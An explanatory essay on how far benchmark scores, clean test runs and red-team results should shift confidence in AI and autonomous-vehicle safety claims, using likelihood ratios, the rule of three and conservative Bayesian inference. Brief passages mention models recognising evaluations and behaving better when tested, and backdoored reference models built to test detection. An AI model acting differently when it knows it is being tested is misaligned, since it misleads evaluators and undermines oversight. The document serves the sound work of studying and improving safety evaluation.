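# How much a benchmark score should shift confidence in a deployment safety claim

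## Test scores, hazards and safety claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring a system's output on them. The benchmark score is the aggregate result, such as the share of images in which software finds the traffic lights. Benchmarks began as research tools, and their scores are useful for comparing systems tested on the same items. Developers, buyers and officials now also consult scores when judging whether a system is safe enough to use, although that judgement is about harm, which few benchmarks measure.

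Safety engineers distinguish harm from hazards, which are situations or behaviours that can lead to harm if circumstances are unfavourable. A car that stops braking as it nears a stationary vehicle is a hazard, even if it doesn't hit anything. Many errors create no hazard. If the software misses a car far down the road, for example, it will usually get another chance to detect it, which it may not get if the car is close. The hazard-relevant error rate is how often a deployed system makes errors that can lead to harm. For the car, it might be the number of times per thousand kilometres that the software loses track of a nearby vehicle for long enough to interrupt braking.

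"In use" refers to the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs and situations that a system meets once people rely on it. For a chat assistant, this includes many requests about homework and recipes, and a small share from people who want help with a crime and have learned to disguise it. OpenAI has published an estimated error rate for such a mix. Using people's conversations with an earlier model, it expected 99.9534% of outputs from its language model GPT-5.4 Thinking to comply with its harassment policy, which means about one violation in 2,150 outputs.

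A deployment safety claim is a statement that a system, used in a specified setting, causes a specified harm no more often than a specified rate. An example is "This automated vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles on the roads of this city." "The model is safe" doesn't qualify, because no observation could show it to be false.

### Scores in release decisions

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven points, several of them based on test results. For example, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. In the longer and more technical *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that the model's resistance to instructions hidden in third-party content is 99.79%, up from 96.23%. The card also warns that error rates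 on OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations do not represent average traffic. Six days after the release, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. These caveats are sound, but they do not establish how far a score of 99.79% should shift a reader's opinion about safety.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses than for the previous Opus model, and judges overall that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that regulators have begun to treat safety evaluations as the main empirical basis for oversight. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, found that static benchmarks are used in deployment criteria,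 marketing, procurement guidelines and policy debate, but thought them poorly suited to showing how deployed systems behave.

Summary scores are also becoming more common. On 1 December 2026, the index described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combined four public evaluations with a new adversarial one to help users and decision-makers choose among models. Such an index ranks models by how well they refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, but buyers still have to work out which claim about their own setting the score supports. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) would require each score to be paired with such a claim, because it holds that a score has meaning for deployment only once someone has specified the action it is meant to support.

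### Safety cases

Industries with a longer history of dangerous machinery use test results as part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have since adopted them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts as claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a car can stop from 40 km/h within 15 metres. The log of 200 test stops is the evidence, and the argument is the reason for thinking that the loads, tyres and road surfaces in those tests resemble the ones customers will have.

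A benchmark score serves as evidence in a safety case, and the argument built on it is often the weak part. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) takes two sample claims from an earlier safety-case template for autonomous vehicles. One sets a limit of 89 crashes per million miles, and the other states that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detection rate bears on the crash limit because it lacks a linking argument, the reasoning that connects a component's test results to the rate of harm caused by the whole system.

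Feakins and colleagues make a more basic criticism of safety cases for advanced AI. Many of these cases argue that a model is safe because its developer looked for dangerous behaviour just before release and found none. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. Lee and colleagues explain part of the difference. The classical method assumes that engineers understand how components behave and that the same input gives the same output, but developers discover much of what a language model can do only after training it. A safety case for a language model therefore relies more on tests than one for a jet engine does, which is a good reason to be exact about how much those tests can show.

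### A language model and a vehicle detector

AdvBench is a widely cited set of 520 prompts that solicit harmful answers from language models. Suppose that a developer runs all 520 on a new model and finds no harmful answer. Someone might rest this claim on the result:

> When the public uses it as a chat assistant, the model gives help that contributes to a serious physical injury in at most one in ten million conversations.

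The other example is a real measurement. Salay and colleagues tested PointPillars, software that locates road users in the three-dimensional scans of a laser sensor. They ran it on 1,479 scans, or frames, of uncrowded scenes with a car ahead, and it missed that car in 5.2% of them. The corresponding claim might be:

> In clear summer daylight in a small city, at up to 40 km/h, missed detections cause a vehicle with this detector to hit a stationary car at most once in ten million kilometres.

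Both rates are illustrative, and either may not be strict enough. A chat service with a hundred million conversations a day could satisfy the first claim and still contribute to ten serious injuries each day.

At first sight the language model has a perfect mark and the detector an alarming one. The sensor produces ten frames a second, so a 5.2% miss rate means that the car ahead vanishes from view about once every two seconds. Yet a vehicle with such a detector need not crash every two seconds, and a model with a perfect mark may still give harmful answers. Between score and claim lie four inferences:

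*observed score → error rate on items of that kind → error rate on deployment inputs → rate of hazardous errors → rate of harm*

**From the observed score to the error rate on such items.** The doubt at this step is whether the score is partly due to chance. A model that gives harmful answers to a small fraction of AdvBench-like prompts may, by luck, give none on a sample of 520. Kaur calculates that no harmful answers in 520 puts a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, about one in 174, on the underlying rate. At any higher rate, a run with no harmful answers would occur less than one time in twenty. Chance matters less for the detector. Salay and colleagues add a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence, which raises the observed 5.2% to 6.7%. Of the four doubts, this is the only one that testing more items of the same kind can reduce.

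Test items may differ from what the system meets in use. Kaur gives an extreme case in which every harmful answer comes from one type of request that the test rarely samples but that makes up most real traffic. The deployed model then often gives harmful answers despite a clean test result. Without some assumption linking the mix of requests in the test to the mix in deployment, a clean result places no upper limit on the deployment error rate. A test can also overstate that rate, as with OpenAI's difficult conversations, where the model probably errs more often than in ordinary use.

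A model may also have seen the test items during training, or may behave differently because it recognises a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expected evaluations to grow more misleading over time, and so read a newer OpenAI model's nearly unchanged alignment scores as a step backwards. OpenAI had reported more signs that this model recognised evaluations. The detector cannot recognise a test, but its frames come from fair-weather daytime driving in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. The claim above deliberately repeats those conditions, and without the words "clear summer daylight", the score would have little bearing on it.

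**From errors to hazardous errors.** The test may count the wrong errors. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. In the vehicle that Salay and colleagues studied, tracking software remembers the car ahead and drops it only after nine consecutive missed frames, so one missed frame is harmless. The hazard arises when misses accumulate as the vehicle approaches a stationary car, but the 5.2% is measured on single frames. For language models, Kaur notes that a stricter grader finds a higher harm rate in the same model. An answer that breaks the grader's rule may also be useless to a criminal, who may get much more help from a series of answers that each look innocent.

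**From hazardous errors to harm.** Salay and colleagues write the crash probability for each type of dangerous scenario as a product of three terms: how often the scenario arises, how often the hazardous pattern of misses occurs within it, and how often that pattern then ends in a crash. A detector test helps estimate only the second term, so the other two remain uncertain. The corresponding terms for a chat assistant are harder to estimate because they include whether a person acts on the answer and whether another safeguard intervenes. OpenAI ran its difficult conversations without the safeguards used with the released model, so users may receive fewer harmful answers than the model alone would give.

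### Prior odds and Bayes' rule

With so many doubts on the way, a score can hardly prove a safety claim. It can still change how confident a reasonable person should be, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The prior odds are the odds between "unsafe" and "safe" before the result is known. If one system in five of a certain type turns out unsafe, the prior odds are 1 to 4. Then

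posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe.

Suppose that 20 of 100 systems are unsafe, and that an unsafe system passes a certain test 30% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time. Then 6 unsafe systems and 72 safe ones pass, so a pass lowers the probability that a system is unsafe from 20% to just under 8%. Equivalently, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.3/0.9, or one third, which moves the odds that a system is unsafe from 1:4 to 1:12. If the test were easier, so that unsafe systems passed 80% of the time and safe ones still passed 90% of the time, the same score would lower the probability only to about 18%.

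Whether 8% is low enough depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to needlessly delay a safe one. Kaur's rule is to release a system only when the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L, where L is how many times worse the first mistake is than the second. A regulator who thinks it is a hundred times worse needs odds no higher than 1 to 100. A probability of 8% is odds of about 1 to 12, so that regulator should still wait.

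Most calculations of this kind also assume that errors are independent, meaning that learning one has occurred doesn't change the probability of another. Their probabilities can be multiplied only if this is true. If the detector's misses were independent, it would miss the car in two given frames with probability 0.052 × 0.052, or about 0.27%. Salay and colleagues make this assumption for typical cars but doubt it for unusual ones, because a first miss of an unusual car probably means that the detector will miss it in every later frame. A long run of misses would then be as likely as a single miss.

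The same assumption of independence matters for the language model, both in the test and in use. An attacker can try again after a refusal. At a harm rate of 0.57% per attempt, which the clean run on 520 prompts does not rule out, a hundred independent attempts would succeed at least once about 44% of the time. If the attempts are all rewordings of one request, the model may well refuse them all for the same reason, and the attacker's chance is lower. But Kaur points out that test prompts also come in families of rewordings, so the 520 clean answers may amount to far fewer than 520 independent trials.

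## The likelihood ratio of a test result

The weight of a test result as evidence is its likelihood ratio, the factor by which the result multiplies the odds of a claim. Likelihood ratios from independent tests multiply, so many writers add their logarithms instead. In base 2, the unit is the bit: one bit doubles or halves the odds, and ten bits change them by a factor of about a thousand.

Calculating a ratio requires a definite failure rate for each hypothesis. Let p₁ be the rate if the system is unsafe, and p₀ the lower rate if it is safe. In n independent trials, a system with failure rate p produces any particular sequence of k failures and n − k successes with probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). The number of possible sequences is the same under both hypotheses and cancels, which leaves

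likelihood ratio = (p₁/p₀)^k × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^(n − k).

Each failure multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by p₁/p₀, and each success multiplies them by a number slightly below 1.

A score of 30 errors on 1,000 items favors an error rate of 2% over one of 5% by a factor of about 14. Each error multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 2.5, so the 30 errors raise those odds by a factor of about 870 billion. Each of the 970 correct answers multiplies them by only 0.969, but together they lower the odds by a factor of about 12.5 trillion. If the odds of "unsafe" (the 5% rate) were 1 to 4 before the test, they are about 1 to 58 after it, and the probability has fallen from 20% to 1.7%.

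A system with a 2% error rate would make exactly 30 errors on 1,000 items only 0.8% of the time, and a system with a 5% rate would do so only 0.06% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities determines how far the result shifts the odds, so it does not matter that both are small. The ratio depends on the number of items. Three errors on 100 items is also a score of 3%, but it shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. The ratio also depends on the two error rates being compared. If "unsafe" meant an error rate of 3% instead of 5%, the same 30 errors would shift the odds about ninefold towards "unsafe". Interpreting a score of 3% therefore requires knowing both the number of items and the rates being compared.

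### Clean results

With no failures, k is zero and the likelihood ratio simplifies to [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n. For small failure rates, its natural logarithm is close to −n(p₁ − p₀), which is minus the number of extra failures expected from the unsafe system. A clean run is therefore informative if the unsafe system should have failed two or three more times than the safe one, but it is weak evidence if the expected difference is only a fortieth of a failure. In that case, both systems are almost equally likely to produce no failures.

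Kaur works this out for a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. Kaur sets the safe rate at half the unsafe rate because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction.

| Harm rate if unsafe | Clean result | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 bits (14-fold) towards safe | 2.8 bits (6.8-fold) towards safe |
| 0.5% | 1.9 bits (3.7-fold) towards safe | 0.9 bits (1.8-fold) towards safe |
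| 0.1% | 0.38 bits (1.3-fold) towards safe | 0.63 bits (1.5-fold) towards unsafe |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits (1.03-fold) towards safe | 0.96 bits (1.9-fold) towards unsafe |

The weight of a clean result falls almost in proportion to the harm rate. Turned round, the formula gives the number of clean trials needed for a chosen shift, which is roughly the natural logarithm of the desired factor divided by p₁ − p₀. Kaur's sample sizes, again with the safe rate at half the unsafe one, are as follows:

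| Shift towards safe | 1% if unsafe | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10-fold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. A clean run on it could shift the odds a hundredfold when the unsafe rate is 1%, but less than tenfold when it is 0.1% and less than twofold when it is 0.01%.

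Kaur calls the largest shift that one result can produce within a fixed testing budget the test's *evidential ceiling*. Each direction has its own ceiling. No result on a fixed set of prompts favours safety more than a clean one, so the weight of a clean result is the ceiling for evidence of safety. Combining or relabelling the scores afterwards cannot raise it. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean run cannot double the odds of safety once the unsafe rate is below about one in 72,000. For harms this rare, Kaur advises finding another kind of evidence instead of enlarging benchmarks further, but nobody has measured the rates well enough to know which harms these are.

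The chat assistant's safety claim set a limit of one serious injury in ten million conversations. If each trial were an ordinary conversation with known consequences, it would take about 46 million conversations without an injury to shift the odds tenfold from that rate toward half of it. After 520 such conversations, the odds would have shifted by about 0.003%.

AdvBench, however, consists of requests that most users never make, and a model that answers them harmfully may do so often enough for a modest test to detect. If one conversation in a thousand contained such a request, and one harmful answer in a hundred led to a serious injury, the claim would tolerate harmful answers to 1% of these requests. A test of 520 prompts can provide substantial evidence about whether the rate is above that. Concentrating a test on dangerous situations is therefore a sensible way to assess a claim about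 rare harm with few prompts, but the two assumed fractions then need evidence of their own.

### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Only for rare harms does the table support the view, which people often hold, that a single failure should count for more than any number of successes. When p₁ is 0.01%, a clean run barely changes the odds of "unsafe", while one failure nearly doubles them. The increase can't be much larger because the safe model also fails, half as often.

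At an unsafe rate of 1%, one failure in 520 is evidence of safety. The unsafe model should have failed about five times and the safe one between two and three times, so a single failure fits the safe model better. Kaur calculates that a clean run and a single failure carry equal weight at an unsafe rate of about one in 750, and that the clean run is stronger evidence above that rate. This is correct, but it is easy to misread as implying that a single failure always counts against safety. Above about one in 375, both results favour safety. Only between those two rates does a clean run count more for safety than a single failure counts against it.

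A failure is also evidence on a separate question, whether the model can produce a certain harmful output at all. Suppose that testers extract working instructions for a weapon and then reproduce the result, using a procedure that would wrongly report success 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio for "able" over "unable" is then about 20. A clean run is only weak evidence on this question, since a model that can produce the output but rarely does would probably have passed too. Kaur warns against comparing the 20 with the clean run's 1.3 as though they measured the same thing. Ability may be what matters for harms that a single success makes possible, but the rate matters more for harms that build up with use, such as insults to customers.

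### Upper bounds and false certification

A clean result also puts an upper bound on the failure rate, and calculating it doesn't require choosing a "safe" rate. For 520 clean AdvBench prompts, the 95% bound is 0.57%. This bound is the failure rate p at which a run of n prompts has a 5% chance of being clean. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and −ln 0.05 is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

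This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a zero complication rate. For 2,100 clean trials, the exact formula gives 0.14%.

An observed rate of zero does not always show that a target was met. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes software that screens genetic designs for biological hazards, and reports that it refused none of 288 legitimate plans. The upper bound on the refusal rate is still 1.03%, so the paper records its 1% ceiling as not met. The paper also makes the bound conditional on the plans being independent, which is a large assumption because all 288 came from three templates.

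Upper bounds are less useful in longer calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that when analysts combine several probabilities, each taken from the rule of three, the result is more pessimistic than the 5% level implies. Multiplying three upper bounds to estimate a crash rate, for example, would usually give a figure too high to be a fair 95% bound and much too high to be a best estimate.

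Another way to interpret a clean result is to ask how often an unsafe model would achieve one, which Kaur calls the probability of false certification. A model that answers one prompt in a thousand harmfully would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59.4% of the time and all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73.1% of the time. Keeping this probability below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. For a model that answers one prompt in a hundred harmfully, 299 prompts are enough, and the model would pass AdvBench only 0.5% of the time.

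The 59.4% is only the numerator of the likelihood ratio, not the probability that a model with a clean result is unsafe.

### Choosing the rates to compare

If "safe" means a failure rate of zero, a safe model always passes, and the likelihood ratio of a clean run equals the false-certification probability. At p₁ = 0.1% and n = 520, the ratio is 0.594, a 1.7-fold shift towards safety, compared with 1.3-fold when the safe rate is half of p₁. At p₁ = 1%, the shift is 186-fold with a safe rate of zero and 14-fold with a safe rate of half p₁. The test and its result are the same in each pair, so a quoted shift means little without the safe and unsafe failure rates.

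Setting the safe rate to zero overstates the evidence from clean results. It also makes a single failure decisive. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) observes that if a hypothesis rules out failure altogether, one failure reduces its likelihood to zero. The ratio becomes infinite, and no later run of successes can restore the hypothesis. This is wrong for almost any real system, because a deployment safety claim permits some rate of harm, and a model that meets the claim will occasionally fail.

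The choice of half the unsafe rate also needs justification. It suits the question of whether a new model improves on an old one whose rate is already known. If testers must measure both models, an improvement is much harder to detect. Kaur calculates that a test of AdvBench's size has a 22.6% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, and that an 80% chance requires about 3,700 prompts for each model. For a release decision, it makes more sense to take p₁ as a rate at which one would refuse to release the system and p₀ as a rate at which one would release it without regret. The closer those rates are, the harder they are for any test to distinguish.

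"Unsafe" also covers many failure rates, and a clean run is stronger evidence against high rates than against low ones. Suppose that half of all unsafe models fail on 1% of prompts and the other half on 0.1%, while safe models never fail. The first kind passes all 520 prompts 0.5% of the time and the second 59.4%, so an unsafe model passes about 30% of the time overall. A clean run therefore multiplies the odds that a model is safe by about 3.3, compared with 186 if every unsafe model failed on 1% of prompts. Nearly all the unsafe models that pass are of the 0.1% kind.

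### Discrimination and positive controls

The formula does not require the trials to be fixed prompts. Red teams, groups of people or programs that try to provoke failures, often adapt each attempt to the model's last reply. For such a procedure, the probabilities that it provokes a failure in an unsafe model and in a safe one, which Kaur calls q₁ and q₀, replace p₁ and p₀. If the procedure provokes no failure, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

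If a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure to break a model shifts the odds ninefold towards safety. About 4,400 clean prompts would shift the odds as much if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and safe models on half that. A more aggressive campaign might also break 90% of unsafe models but break 85% of safe ones, perhaps because its grader flags harmless answers. Its failure would shift the odds only 1.5-fold. If it broke 90% of both kinds, its failure would not shift the odds. The strength of the evidence depends on how far apart the two probabilities are, which testers don't show when they report only an attack success rate, as they usually do.

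An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes. Counting every message as a trial would inflate n a hundredfold, and Kaur considers this the most likely way to misuse the method in the evaluator's favour.

To find q₁, testers need a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the fault they are looking for. Without one, when a red team finds nothing, testers can't tell whether the model is safe or the red team is bad at finding faults. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls such models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory mice with induced diseases. For example, researchers have built models with a hidden backdoor, which behave harmfully only when a trigger appears, and then checked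 whether safety measures detect it. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build these reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

A few successes against a control do not establish a high q₁. Suppose that a red team finds the planted fault in ten runs out of ten. Taking q₁ as 100% would make a later unsuccessful campaign conclusive proof of safety. The formula behind the rule of three also applies here, with misses in place of failures, and gives an upper bound of 26% on the team's miss rate. If the team also breaks one safe model in ten, an unsuccessful campaign could shift the odds toward safety by a factor of only 3.5.

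The control must also resemble the model that developers want to judge. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that the control should reliably show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities, and not be identifiable from odd prose or unusual internal activity. Two of the earlier projects it reviews reported only on the first requirement. A clumsy control is easy to catch, so q₁ comes out too high and a clean result on the real model is given too much weight. The same happens if the real model recognises the test and behaves better as a result.

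The other probability, q₀, is harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Where no such model exists, Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀. This may understate how well the procedure discriminates, which is the cautious error when the result is clean.

### How much weight a decision needs

A result can have a respectable weight and still be too weak to act on. To satisfy Kaur's release rule, which allows odds of "unsafe" no higher than 1 to L, the test must shift the odds towards safety by a factor of at least

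L × prior odds.

A regulator who thinks a wrong release is 100 times worse than a needless delay sets L at 100 and needs a 100-fold shift from even odds. That takes 915 clean trials if the unsafe rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. From prior odds of 1 to 4, the regulator needs a 25-fold shift, or 639 clean trials at the 1% rate, so AdvBench's 14-fold shift is still too small. From prior odds of 1 to 10, a tenfold shift is enough, and AdvBench provides it. Whether the same clean result justifies a release can therefore depend on what the regulator had reason to believe before the test.

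Fixed verbal labels for the strength of evidence don't account for how bad each kind of error would be. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a conventional scale from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, on which a factor below 3 is inconclusive, one above 3 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong. The 14-fold shift in the example is "strong" on that scale, but it was less than the regulator needed. The labels suit a scientist deciding which hypothesis to pursue, for whom one kind of error is not a hundred times worse than the other.

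Readers can check such a decision only if developers publish the inputs. Kaur's reporting template includes, for each type of harm, the exact numbers of failures and trials in the same unit, how many answers testers sampled per prompt, and how strongly related prompts tended to fail together. It also includes q₁ with the control that produced it, q₀ or a bound on it, the likelihood ratio, and the threshold with the values of L and the prior odds used to set it. Most of this is record-keeping, but in nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one measurement that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate.

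A reported failure rate should be labeled as per prompt or per answer. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave an answer judged worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, and Anthropic didn't report how many of these were harmful. Users receive answers, so a deployment claim needs the rate per answer, which readers can't calculate from the published figures.

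### Confirmation measures in Assurance 2.0

Philosophers of science have proposed many formulas, called confirmation measures, for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez list eight from the Bayesian literature. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby brought several of them into safety engineering through Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. Below, C is a claim such as "the system is safe" and E is the evidence.

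- Keynes's measure is log [P(C given E) / P(C)]. It compares the probability of the claim after and before the evidence.
- Good's measure is log [P(E given C) / P(E given not C)]. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio with "safe" on top, so that positive values favour safety. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it for codebreaking in the Second World War.
- Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure takes the same two likelihoods and divides their difference by their sum, which confines it to the range from −1 to 1.

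AdvBench's clean run at the 1% harm rate shows how the measures differ. Good's measure gives 3.8 bits whatever the prior odds. Kemeny and Oppenheim's gives 0.86, which falls to 0.13 when the harm rate is 0.1%. Keynes's gives 0.9 bits if the system had an even chance of being safe, but only 0.3 bits if it was already 80% likely to be safe, because a probability of 80% can't rise much further. Good's measure is the natural choice for judging a test rather than the state of one's beliefs.

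*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives an example of evidence that looks good but fails this kind of comparison. Engineers want to show that a test oracle, the means by which they judge whether each test passed, is sound. Their evidence is that it worked well on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed "a little". The oracle would have the same good record on the previous version whether or not it is sound for the changed requirements. The likelihoods are therefore equal, the measure is zero, and the record doesn't support the claim that the oracle is sound for the new version. A developer who checked an automated grader only on an older model's answers has a similar problem if the new model fails in new ways.

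The measures also help decide what to test next. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) show in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first alone, but not surprising if the claim is also true. After many successful tests, another success is unsurprising and adds little, so they recommend a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the program's code.

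In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby advise engineers to use these ideas qualitatively and try different numbers to see what changes, rather than set a rigid pass mark. Practitioners seem even warier. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative information to a single number. This objection is strongest when the inputs are expert guesses and weaker when they are counts of failures in a known number of trials, although choosing the rates still requires judgement.

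*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) describes the most recent version of the method. Assessors first use a measure such as Good's to check that the evidence can discriminate between the claim and its negation. If it can, they state their confidence as the probability of the claim given the evidence. The two numbers can differ widely. In an example from the 2022 report, a medical test detects every case of a disease that 1% of people have, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by ten, but the patient still has only about a 9% chance of having it. AdvBench's 14-fold shift in the odds raises the probability that a system is safe from 80% to 98%, or from 20% to 77%.

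## Prior confidence and failure-free operation

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do. In the United States in 2013, 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. If each mile carries the same independent chance r of a death, the rule of three, with miles in place of prompts, gives the distance n that a fleet must cover without one for 95% confidence:

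n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance, and a single death along the way would mean they had to drive farther. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far longer. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, causing about 96 deaths. More common harms require much less driving. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would support the same kind of claim.

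Kalra and Paddock estimated that their hundred cars would take 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Derek Jones asked why anyone should assume only a hundred cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. His calculation is right, but the number of miles required stays the same, and a fleet of that size consists of cars already in ordinary use. Much of the evidence would therefore arrive after the decision it was supposed to inform.

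### What driverless fleets have logged

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas without a human driver. The total three months earlier was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so at that pace the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July.

Waymo has not necessarily met the RAND standard. The standard requires 275 million miles without a death, but Waymo counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injury. It says it has not yet driven enough to make a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. It also advises against using a national average as the benchmark, because crash rates vary so much from place to place, and instead compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

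The record is strong for less rare harms. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. If "unsafe" means the human rate and "safe" means a tenth of it, the result shifts the odds towards "safe" by a factor of more than 10¹⁹. That factor can't be taken at face value, but chance is no longer a serious explanation for the low crash count. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

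The remaining doubts are about what the miles represent. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and Waymo acknowledges that its cities get no appreciable snow. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California now carry no passenger, which leaves fewer people in the car to be hurt. Waymo responds that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether its car is occupied, have fallen by about as much as injuries. This is a good answer to the concern about empty cars, but it does not show how safe the cars would be on roads where Waymo does not drive.

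### Conservative Bayesian inference

RAND's 95% confidence is not a 95% probability that the cars are safe. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a prior, and a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people could defend one in detail. Analysts often choose a prior because it makes the mathematics easy, and when the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on that choice.

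Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, adapted a way round the problem that researchers had developed for systems such as nuclear protection software. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor proceeds as follows:

1. State only as much of the prior as the evidence supports, for example "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand."
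2. Consider every complete prior that agrees with this statement. There are infinitely many.
3. Work out how much confidence in the safety claim each of them would leave after the observed operation, and adopt the lowest figure.

A theorem makes the third step practicable. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, write ε for the developers' engineering goal, θ for the prior confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than ε, and p for the rate in the safety claim, which is less strict than the goal. After n miles without a failure, the lowest possible confidence in the claim is

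θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The worst prior has only two points, with probability θ exactly at ε and the remainder just above p. A sceptic who must grant that the vehicle has probably met the goal can still suppose that it only just meets it, which makes a clean run as unlikely as possible for a good vehicle. The sceptic can also suppose that a bad vehicle only just violates the claim, because small violations are the hardest to rule out with a clean run. The prior puts no probability between the two points, because any probability there would count in the claim's favour.

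With two points, the calculation becomes Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio for a clean run. The theorem gives the two failure rates, so the analyst no longer has to pick a "safe" and an "unsafe" rate by judgement, but still has to justify ε, θ and p.

In Zhao and colleagues' worked case, a company aims for vehicles a hundred times safer than human drivers (ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile) but claims only that they are as safe as human drivers (p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). It wants 95% confidence, which is odds of 19 to 1. If it is already 90% confident of having met its goal, its odds start at 9 to 1, and the driving has to supply only the missing factor of 19/9:

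n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles.

This is a quarter of the RAND figure. Zhao and colleagues also calculate the mileage for a prior confidence of 10%, and the formula gives the other rows below.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Shift in odds still needed | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 171-fold | 476 million |
| 50% | 19-fold | 273 million |
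| 80% | 4.8-fold | 144 million |
| 90% | 2.1-fold | 69 million |
| 95% | none | 0 |

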